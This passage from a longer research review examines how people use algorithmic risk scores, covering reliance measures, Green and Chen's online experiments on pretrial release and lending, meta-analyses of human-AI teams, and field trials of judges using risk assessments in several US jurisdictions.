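These measures still depend on hindsight. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time in a certain kind of case, following it is sensible, but following it in the other 10% counts as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, but not the outcome. It defines reliance as how often someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

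Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 50 routine cases, the algorithm is right 90% of the time. In 50 unusual cases, it is right only 20% of the time, because the person has information that the algorithm lacks. Always following the algorithm gets 55 right on average, and never following it gets 45. The ideal decision-maker follows it only in the routine cases and gets 45 + 40 = 85. Combining the two can therefore add at most 30 correct answers, on average, over always following the algorithm.

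Suppose that a real person follows the algorithm 60 times, in 40 routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets 65 right, 20 fewer than the ideal. Someone who had to follow it 60 times but chose the best cases would get 79 right. The person therefore loses six correct answers by following the algorithm too often and 14 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss ("discrimination" here means telling cases apart). They divide each by the possible improvement, which gives 0.2 and about 0.47.

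The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the algorithm is overall may correct how often they follow it, but reducing the discrimination loss requires helping them see where it tends to fail. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. They had relied on it too much, but this accounted for little of the loss, most of which came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both would have barely improved on the AI alone. Researchers can learn little from such a study about whether people and AI complement each other.

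This approach is the most informative reliance measure, but it needs more data. Researchers have to know each person's own answer and the correct one, and estimate how often the person and the algorithm are each right in similar cases. If every case is a unique text, there may be no similar cases, so researchers have to group cases or report a range.

### Missing outcomes

Every measure so far except influence and deviation requires knowing the outcome. If a court detains someone until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when staff had granted a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such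 records when staff had refused a loan that the AI would have granted.

Green and Chen avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a lender had granted. Their scores are therefore sound for those cases, but may not apply to people whom judges considered too risky to release. Researchers can also fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tries five ways to do this, but all require assumptions about what detained people would have done.

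A randomised trial makes some of these assumptions unnecessary. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that it can show how much advice changes the error rate even though the error rate itself stays unknown. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it:

| | Released and returned | Released and did not return | Detained |
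|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| With advice | 590 | 130 | 280 |

Because chance decided which cases got advice, both groups should contain about the same number, N, of people who would return if released. The judges wrongly detained N − 560 people without advice and N − 590 with it. Advice therefore prevented 30 wrong detentions, whatever N is, as well as ten wrong releases. The method assumes that advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

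Adding up the errors requires deciding how bad each kind is, and counting them equally is one such decision. D'Amour points out that in lending, a default hurts the lender while a wrong refusal hurts the applicant.

The trial provides less evidence about what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. If the algorithm would release 50 people whom the judges detained, it might make anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the judges on those cases to 50 more, so researchers can only report a range.

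### Biased outcomes

Even a complete set of outcomes can be misleading if it records arrests instead of crimes, because arrests also depend on where the police patrol. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on how people behave, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse.

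The same bias affects studies of advice. A judge who sensibly discounts a high score for someone from a heavily policed area may be rated less accurate, because the records count arrests rather than crimes. A study could then conclude that judges should follow the algorithm more closely. Researchers can test how much their results depend on this bias, but they can't simply correct it, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate offending under different assumptions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that arrest records also have missing outcomes, because rearrests before trial appear only for people whom courts released.

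Influence and deviation avoid both problems because they don't use outcomes, so researchers can calculate them for detained defendants too. These measures can show that people treat two groups differently, but not which group they judge more accurately.

### Repeated advice

Most studies also treat each decision as separate, although a judge may see thousands of scores. Over time people may learn when to trust a tool, start to follow it automatically, or stop reading it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring four effects. As an invented example, suppose that after ten weeks the share of correct decisions is:

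- 70% among people who have never had advice
- 78% among people who get it for the first time that week
- 74% among people who have had it all along
- 66% among people who had it until that week and then lost it

The immediate effect of advice is +8 points (78 − 70). The habituation effect, the change as people get used to advice, is −4 (74 − 78). These add up to the global effect of +4, the difference between always and never having advice. The skilling effect is −4 (66 − 70), which suggests that people have become worse at deciding alone. Reporting only the global effect would hide both the fading benefit and the lost skill.

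Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice, as the trial in Dane County did. Each person then sees advice in only some cases and gets less practice with it than in normal use. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and constant use would eventually make people 20 points more likely to agree with it. If they see it in half their cases, agreement rises by only ten points. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, so the trial would underestimate the long-run benefit by six points. The Dane County researchers tested whether advice in one case affected later ones and found no evidence that it did, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

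Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop getting it at different times. This makes all four effects measurable. But in their simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect better than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure had a strong effect, and more than 3,600 when it had a weak one. A large hospital network might be able to enrol 175, but a county court with a handful of judges could not. The design also assumes that colleagues don't influence each other's use of the tool and that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. The second assumption rules out tools that adapt to their users, as many language models do.

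## Experiments on pretrial release and lending

Green and Chen ran their first experiment in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They excluded workers who failed checks of attention or understanding, which left 554 participants. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants, drawn at random from a set of 500, and estimated each defendant's risk of violating the terms of release. The defendants were real people whom American courts had released after arrests between 1990 and 2009.

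Each profile listed the defendant's age, offence, earlier arrests and convictions, any missed court dates, race and gender. The model used all of these except race and gender. Participants were randomly assigned to see the profile alone (250 people) or with the model's risk score (304 people).

### Accuracy with and without the score

Accuracy in the table is the average squared-error score, where higher is better. A false positive is a defendant who kept to the terms of release but whose predicted risk was above a 50% threshold.

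| | Average accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap between people's own accuracy and the model's, and the figure was almost the same for black and white defendants. But only 23.7% of advised participants did better than the model on the 25 cases they judged, and 64.1% did worse.

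In an optional question at the end, 156 of the advised participants described how they had used the score. About half said they had started from it and adjusted, while 37% said they had formed their own view before taking the score into account. Both groups averaged 0.79. The ten people who copied the score averaged 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. These last two groups are tiny, but Green and Chen found no strategy that did better than copying the score.

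### Race and the use of the score

Green and Chen use "disparate interactions" to mean that people respond differently to the same kind of advice depending on the group of the person being judged. They looked for such interactions by comparing influence and deviation between black and white defendants.

When the score was higher than the estimates of people without advice, it had more influence for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was about the same for both races, 0.61 and 0.60.

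Green and Chen report that higher scores had a 25.9% stronger influence on estimates for black defendants than for white defendants, but the absolute difference was small. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when they compared defendants (p = 0.076). It was significant when they counted every prediction separately, but that treats one participant's 25 answers as if they came from 25 people. The difference came almost entirely from cases where the score was ten points above the unadvised estimate.

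Departures from the score followed a similar pattern. Participants matched the score in 40.8% of predictions for both races. They went above it in 30.0% of predictions for black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. On average, their predictions were 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

Only some of this was a direct response to race. Green and Chen ran regressions to see which facts about a defendant were associated with greater influence of the score or larger departures from it, controlling for the others. When the score was above the unadvised estimate, race, a violent charge and more convictions were each associated with greater influence. Race had no significant effect of its own on departures from the score. People went above the score for defendants who were younger, had a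 violent charge, or had more arrests, convictions or missed court dates.

The model's estimate already reflected all of those facts, so participants were counting them twice. Suppose a model estimates a defendant's risk at 40%, but would have estimated 30% without the defendant's three convictions. A participant who sees 40%, notices the convictions and answers 50% has added their effect a second time. Black defendants in the data had more arrests on average (4.3 against 3.1) and more convictions (2.2 against 1.6), so double-counting raised their risk estimates more often, even when the participant paid no attention to race.

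Teaching people that the score already includes the criminal record might reduce double-counting, but it would not stop people from believing a high score more readily when the defendant is black.

### Six ways to present a score

In March 2019, Green and Chen tested whether presenting the advice differently would help. They gave 1,156 people the pretrial task and asked another 732 to do a similar task, estimating how likely borrowers were to default. The loans came from the online lender Lending Club, and the profiles covered income, credit score, home ownership and the terms of the loan. Each participant judged 40 cases from a set of 300, in one of six conditions chosen at random.

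| Condition | What participants saw | Pretrial accuracy | Loans accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | The profile and the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | The model's estimate, already selected as the answer | About the same as plain score | About the same as plain score |
| Update | The profile, then the estimate and a chance to answer again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
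| Explanation | The estimate and the facts that had pushed it up or down | About the same as plain score | About the same as plain score |
| Feedback | The estimate and, after each answer, the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

"About the same" means that the difference from the plain score was not statistically significant.

The pretrial baseline group did no better than someone who answered 50% every time without reading the profiles. In the pretrial sample, 32.3% of defendants violated the terms of release, so answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.781, better than people shown the plain score and level with the Update group. On loans, where 26% of borrowers defaulted, answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, better than people shown the plain score but worse than the Update group. Much of the benefit of advice may therefore have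 come from moving extreme guesses towards the average, which doesn't require distinguishing between defendants.

Some courts treat the tool's recommendation as the presumptive answer and require judges to justify any override. The Default condition imitated this by filling in the model's estimate in advance, which did not significantly change accuracy. Participants could change the estimate with one click and without explaining why, so the result has little bearing on rules that make overrides difficult.

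The Update group, who decided first and could then revise their answer after seeing the score, did best in both settings. They closed 60% of the gap to the model on pretrial cases and 82% on loans, compared with 46% and 68% for people shown the plain score. Green and Chen found that much of this improvement came from the scores on earlier cases, which had taught participants what a typical risk looked like. Earlier research on structured decisions supports a different explanation, that people think harder about a case when they have to commit to an answer. But roughly two-thirds of the pretrial improvement and three-quarters of the loans improvement were already present in participants' first answers, before they saw the score for the case at hand. Those answers averaged 0.772 on pretrial cases and 0.799 on loans, well above the baseline group's averages and nearly as good as the answers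 of people who saw the plain score. A judge who has already seen thousands of scores may have little left to gain from this kind of learning.

Telling participants the outcome of each case eliminated the benefit of the risk score on pretrial cases, because many began to answer 0% or 100% after learning whether the first defendant had violated release. On the first pretrial case, 42.9% of participants in this condition matched the model's estimate. Over the next 39 cases, an average of 26.4% did. The share of 0% answers rose by a factor of 1.8 on pretrial cases and 2.8 on loans. Participants seem to have concluded that, because outcomes are always yes or no, their predictions should be too. Under the squared-error rule, a prediction of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong earns no points.

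The explanation condition listed the facts that had made the estimate notably higher or lower. Green and Chen hoped this would stop people from double-counting those facts, but accuracy did not improve. They do not give a cause, but one plausible reason is that the explanation contained only facts already in the profile. Learning that three convictions raised a score is useful to someone who knows that the convictions were for trivial offences twenty years ago. The participants knew nothing of that kind, so they could see why a score was high but could not tell whether it was wrong.

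Average accuracy was higher in conditions where participants matched the model more often. Green and Chen estimated that changing the presentation from Feedback to Update had as much effect as making the model 3.4% more accurate on pretrial cases, or 4.3% more accurate on loans.

### Reliability and fairness across the conditions

Green and Chen repeated their three reliability checks, on confidence, ratings of the model and reliance on it, for all five forms of advice in both settings, which made 30 tests. One test showed the desired relationship. On loans, people given explanations relied more on the model where it did better. Eight tests showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction, and the other 21 showed no relationship. The first experiment had similar results, although its participants could tell how heavily they had relied on the score.

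Participants outside the Feedback condition never learned any outcomes, so they had almost no basis for judging their own accuracy or the model's, and they can hardly be faulted for rating the model incorrectly. But judges and loan officers also learn outcomes late or never, and courts that rely on judges to recognise a bad score are expecting them to do the same task.

Green and Chen could assess fairness only in the pretrial cases, because the loan data did not record race. When the score was higher than participants' unadvised estimate, it influenced them more for black defendants than for white defendants under all five forms of advice, and the difference was significant in three. With the plain score, influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In every condition, participants' final estimates were also above the score on average for black defendants and below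 it for white defendants. The gap was 2.3 percentage points with the plain score, 4.1 with Feedback and 0.6 with Update.

The Update condition came close to meeting the fairness standard. Its 0.6-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and its difference in influence was only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for the plain score. The two influence figures are not fully comparable, because Green and Chen measured influence in the Update condition from each person's own first answer and in the other conditions from the baseline group's average. The 0.07 difference was still statistically significant, so they concluded that no condition met the standard.

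The bias ran in the same direction in both experiments but differed in size. Showing people a plain score for a white defendant had an influence of 0.54 in one experiment and 0.12 in the other, although the task was nearly identical. Influence is a ratio that becomes unstable when people and the model nearly agree, and the second sample included only 122 white defendants. The results are much stronger evidence that people responded differently depending on the defendant's race than they are for any particular estimate of the difference.

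### From predictions to decisions

Judges release or detain people rather than submit probabilities, and lenders approve or refuse loans. In a follow-up published in 2021, Green and Chen tested whether a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk in such decisions. They ran the experiment in May 2020 with 2,140 online participants.

To separate this effect from a change in the risk estimate itself, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each defendant seemed to the person deciding. Asking the deciders would have drawn their attention to risk, which was the effect under study, so separate groups made the predictions and the decisions. Within each setting, half the participants saw a risk score and half did not. In each half, about a quarter of the people predicted the risk of 40 cases, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Green and Chen used the average prediction for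 a defendant to estimate how risky that defendant seemed to the deciders who had received the same information.

The two settings were pretrial release and a government programme of home improvement loans, which is partly meant to help people on low incomes. The instructions described the competing aims, and the score came without a recommendation.

For loans, the score lowered participants' average prediction of risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their predictions more accurate. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, although the lower predictions alone should have led participants to approve more loans. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the estimated chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

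In the pretrial setting, seeing the score made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but it fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap in detention widened from 8.8 to 10.4 points.

Green and Chen then used simulations to estimate how much of this came from the change in how people weighed risk. They compared a world in which the score altered only people's predictions with one in which it altered the weighing as well:

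- On loans, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only predictions. With the change in weighing, it was 23.2%, a difference of 8.3 points.
- In the pretrial setting, the racial gap would have been 5.6 points if the score had changed only predictions, and was 7.5 with the change in weighing.

The simulated racial gaps are estimates for a larger set of defendants, so they differ from the observed ones. In the simulations, the change in weighing also reduced detention, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, and lowered the false positive rate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one values less detention against a wider racial gap, but Green and Chen object that nobody would have chosen it.

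Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The design is weak because it uses one group's predictions to infer another group's beliefs. Predictors earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders did not, so the deciders had less reason to study the score. If many of them ignored it, loan applicants would have seemed as risky to them as before and the rejection rate would have stayed flat, which is roughly what happened. Green and Chen would then have mistaken inattention for caution. Inattention explains the pretrial result less well, because the detention rate did change. Green and Chen say their data also rule out the possibility that the score made people more confident in their estimates. The pretrial result is probably safer evidence that scores change how people weigh risk, even though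 the loans result is larger.

### From online workers to judges

None of the participants was a judge or a loan officer, and their answers did not affect real defendants. In the first experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents. The score improved participants' performance from 0.756 to 0.786, which earned them about a quarter of a cent more per defendant, or six cents over the session. The average session lasted 20 minutes and half the participants finished within 12, so the experiment could not show how people behave after using a tool for a year.

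Green and Chen list several ways a courtroom might differ from their experiments. Judges know more about pretrial risk than the participants did and usually receive more information about the tool. They may also trust it less. In one survey, fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical assessment could outperform their own predictions. A score would then influence judges less than it influenced participants. Racial differences could be larger in court, because a judge sees a face and a name, while participants read the word "black" or "white". The prediction task also left out due process.

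They give two reasons to take the results seriously anyway. First, professionals have shown many of the same biases as everyone else in other experiments. The framing of a question sways judges much as it does lay people, and professional traders have shown more aversion to losses than students. Second, the results resemble some findings from American courts, where judges have responded more harshly to black defendants than to others with similar scores. Also, when 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions in an experiment, seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one.

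This is reasonable support for the idea that the same mechanisms exist in professionals, but it says little about their strength. The support is also stronger for some findings than for others. Double-counting requires only that a person see both a score and the facts behind it, and courts that use the Public Safety Assessment show judges both. The collapse in the Feedback condition depended on immediate feedback about outcomes, which no court can provide.

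Experts can also do things that the online participants could not. Green and Chen cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) as evidence that practitioners override some erroneous scores in real use. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An average influence of 0.6 would describe that behaviour poorly because it would hide the cases where the score had no influence.

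Green and Chen call Mechanical Turk experiments "no substitute for in situ evaluations" but see them as a way to diagnose problems early. They propose testing a tool on lay people first, then on professionals in a laboratory, and then in real use. Lay experiments are worth running because they are quick and cheap and can take place before a tool affects anyone. A bad result is a reason to investigate further, but a good result would be weaker evidence, since a tool that helps online workers could still fail in a busy court.

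### How typical the results are

Other experiments have mostly produced the same ranking: people with advice did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person and the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It does not include Green and Chen's 2019 papers, so it serves as a separate check on them.

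Vaccaro and colleagues measure the difference between two averages in standard deviations of individual results. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so complementarity was not the usual outcome.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 when people were better. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing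 when to trust the machine. Green and Chen's participants did worse than the model at both of their tasks, so their results fit this pattern.

The results behind these averages vary widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show neither a clear loss nor a clear gain. The meta-analysis pools measures of performance, so it cannot show whether racial differences like those in Green and Chen's experiments are common.

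*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update published in October 2026, used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it adds no new evidence about risk scores. But it suggests that the shortfall isn't limited to them, since it also appears with much more capable systems and in an almost entirely different set of studies. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently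 outperform the model alone.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 update Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. If that also holds for risk scores, Green and Chen's experiments, which used online workers, may understate how much advice improves predictions.

The syntheses report slightly better results for explanations than Green and Chen's experiment did. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. The 2026 update found a larger improvement over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but that comparison is between different studies, which also differed in other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies of explanations and found that they added only a small gain over AI advice without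 them. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Green and Chen's result looks least typical with regard to feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the outcomes. When people received explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, but that estimate comes from only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people need to see outcomes to learn when to believe an explanation, and that most experiments don't show them.

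The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Berger and colleagues compared studies that differed in feedback, but none of those studies had varied it deliberately. Green and Chen did, so their evidence is stronger for the tasks they used. But feedback is hard to learn from in those tasks. If a defendant with a 30% risk returns to court, that is almost no evidence of whether the 30% estimate was right, whereas a person who mislabels a photograph of a bird can look again and see the mistake. Berger and colleagues also found no benefit from feedback in studies without explanations. Green and Chen tested feedback and explanations in separate conditions, so their experiment does not show whether participants would have done better with both.

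## How judges use risk scores in court

A judge who receives a risk score in court also has to consider a police report, a list of charges and sometimes arguments from two lawyers. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, reports that pretrial hearings last two to five minutes. Field studies in several American states have found that scores change some decisions under these conditions, though usually by less than reformers hoped.

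### From arrest to bail decision

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that began giving judges algorithmic advice in the mid-2000s. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges to produce two scores, one from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court and one from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. It then groups each into a score from 1 to 6, and the judge's report shows only these grouped scores.

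The risk scores come with a recommendation. About 25% of defendants are recommended for release without conditions, 11% for release with phone check-ins, and 48% for release with in-person check-ins. The other 16% have the top score for risk of a new arrest, which always leads to a recommendation to detain.

The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, including race, gender, address and a description of the charges. If a supervisor approves, a pretrial services officer can add a recommendation to override the algorithm, so a judge may receive two conflicting recommendations. Officers do this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. In one example, the algorithm recommended releasing a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer disagreed, noting a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar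 charges. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people working in pretrial services and courts across eight jurisdictions and also found that officers could override the tool.

Judges in this city can override the algorithm for any reason. They generally decide from the report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor is almost never there. A judge who sets money bail typically requires a deposit of 10% of the amount, so release may depend on the defendant's savings. About 83% of defendants are released at some point before trial.

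The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, but they still paid attention to the advice. Where the recommendation switches from release to detention on the detailed scale, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points, even though defendants just either side of the switch have almost the same score.

### Kentucky, Virginia and Texas

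Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found that the tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to about 35% and then fell back. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the total release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which includes people who paid bail, rose from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it to 100%. According to The Intercept (2020), nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and there were no penalties for ignoring them.

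The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more readily, but individual judges also treated Black and white moderate-risk defendants differently. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. These decisions, which sent people to jail, show the pattern Green and Chen called disparate interactions.

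Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores, and seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson's summary for the Harvard Data Science Initiative (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021) adds that judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower the prison population.

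The effect of risk scores disappeared even faster in a large Texas county. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared defendants who arrived just before and just after the county introduced its tool overnight, since the two groups should have been similar. Releases on bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. The sociologist Angèle Christin, who observed courts directly, also found staff who often disregarded the scores they had.

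Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2014 and changed other pretrial policies at about the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The other reforms may explain much of this result, since the county had a risk assessment before the switch.

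In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research published mostly between 2010 and 2025 and conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the studies they draw on compare periods or places, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool, a problem that a randomised trial avoids.

### The Dane County trial

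A court employee in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave each case a number as it came in. The clerk's office printed the PSA report for the hearing only if the last digit was even. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a report. Defendants with and without reports had similar ages, criminal histories and charges.

Imai and colleagues estimated the PSA's average effect by subtracting one group's results from the other's. Their interim data covered 1,891 people's first arrests in the trial. Judges granted a signature bond, which requires no money, in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA (74.8%) and 705 of 948 cases with it (74.4%).

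An unchanged average could still hide better decisions, if judges became stricter with dangerous defendants and more lenient with harmless ones. To look for this, Imai and colleagues divided defendants into three types:

- Safe defendants would not commit a new crime whatever the judge decided.
- Preventable cases would commit one only if the judge released them.
- Risky defendants would commit one either way.

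Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because each defendant gets only one decision. But the trial does provide information about the types as groups, if two assumptions hold. One is that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. The other is that a stricter decision never causes a crime. Safe and risky defendants then behave the same way whatever the judge does, so any difference in crime between the two halves of the trial must come from the preventable cases:

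change in strictness towards preventable cases = (crime rate without PSA − crime rate with PSA) / share of preventable cases

In the interim data, 28.0% of defendants committed a new crime without the PSA and 27.3% with it. If 10% of defendants were preventable cases, judges would have been stricter with an extra 7% of them (0.007 / 0.10). If only 5% were, the figure would be 14%. The data therefore show the direction of the effect but not its size, and the difference in crime was small enough to be due to chance.

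To estimate the size, the researchers had to assume that their records included everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This was doubtful, because lawyers sometimes mentioned a job or family that the records left out, so the researchers also calculated how much their results would change if such facts mattered. The assumption that a stricter decision never causes crime could also be wrong, for example if paying bail leaves someone desperate for money.

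The interim analysis found little overall effect. The PSA may have made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men, widening an existing gap between the sexes, but this finding is tentative because only 400 of the defendants were women. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

The final results arrived in January 2024. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. The shift was clear among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity:

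| | Signature bond | Bail of $500 or less | Higher bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| With the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |

This is compatible with the unchanged average in the interim data, because higher scores led to more cash bail and lower scores to less. But these changes in bail had no detectable effect on defendants. About 28% committed new crimes with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

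Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA separated defendants by risk only weakly in Dane County, whereas in New Mexico the lowest- and highest-scoring groups differed greatly. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, say, a low cash bail. If the PSA made decisions stricter for 13% of these people, the size of the shift in the table, new crime would fall by 0.05 × 0.13, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. A trial of roughly 4,700 cases could not distinguish so small a drop from chance. Even a much better score would probably have done little to reduce crime through this decision.

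The prosecutor and the defence lawyer had the printout at the same time as the judge. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving the score to all three, including any arguments the lawyers based on it. A defence lawyer could also have told the client about the score, but this probably would not have changed the client's behaviour much.

Before the results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

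### Judge alone, judge with the tool, tool alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, but staff calculated its recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues used these recommendations to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone in the interim data. Imai and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Utah trial has similar figures for 9,855 cases in four counties. The table gives each kind of disagreement as a share of all cases.

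| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released, tool recommended something stricter | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

The PSA led judges in both Dane County and Utah to agree with its recommendation in about six more cases out of every hundred, even though Dane County held hearings with lawyers and Utah judges decided alone from a file. When judges disagreed with the tool, those in Dane County were usually more lenient and those in Utah were much harsher.

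Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge set cash bail for a defendant who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or granted a signature bond to one who would have done neither. They again assumed that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision, and found that the PSA made almost no difference to judges' error rate. It also did not make judges noticeably better at choosing which of its recommendations to reject.

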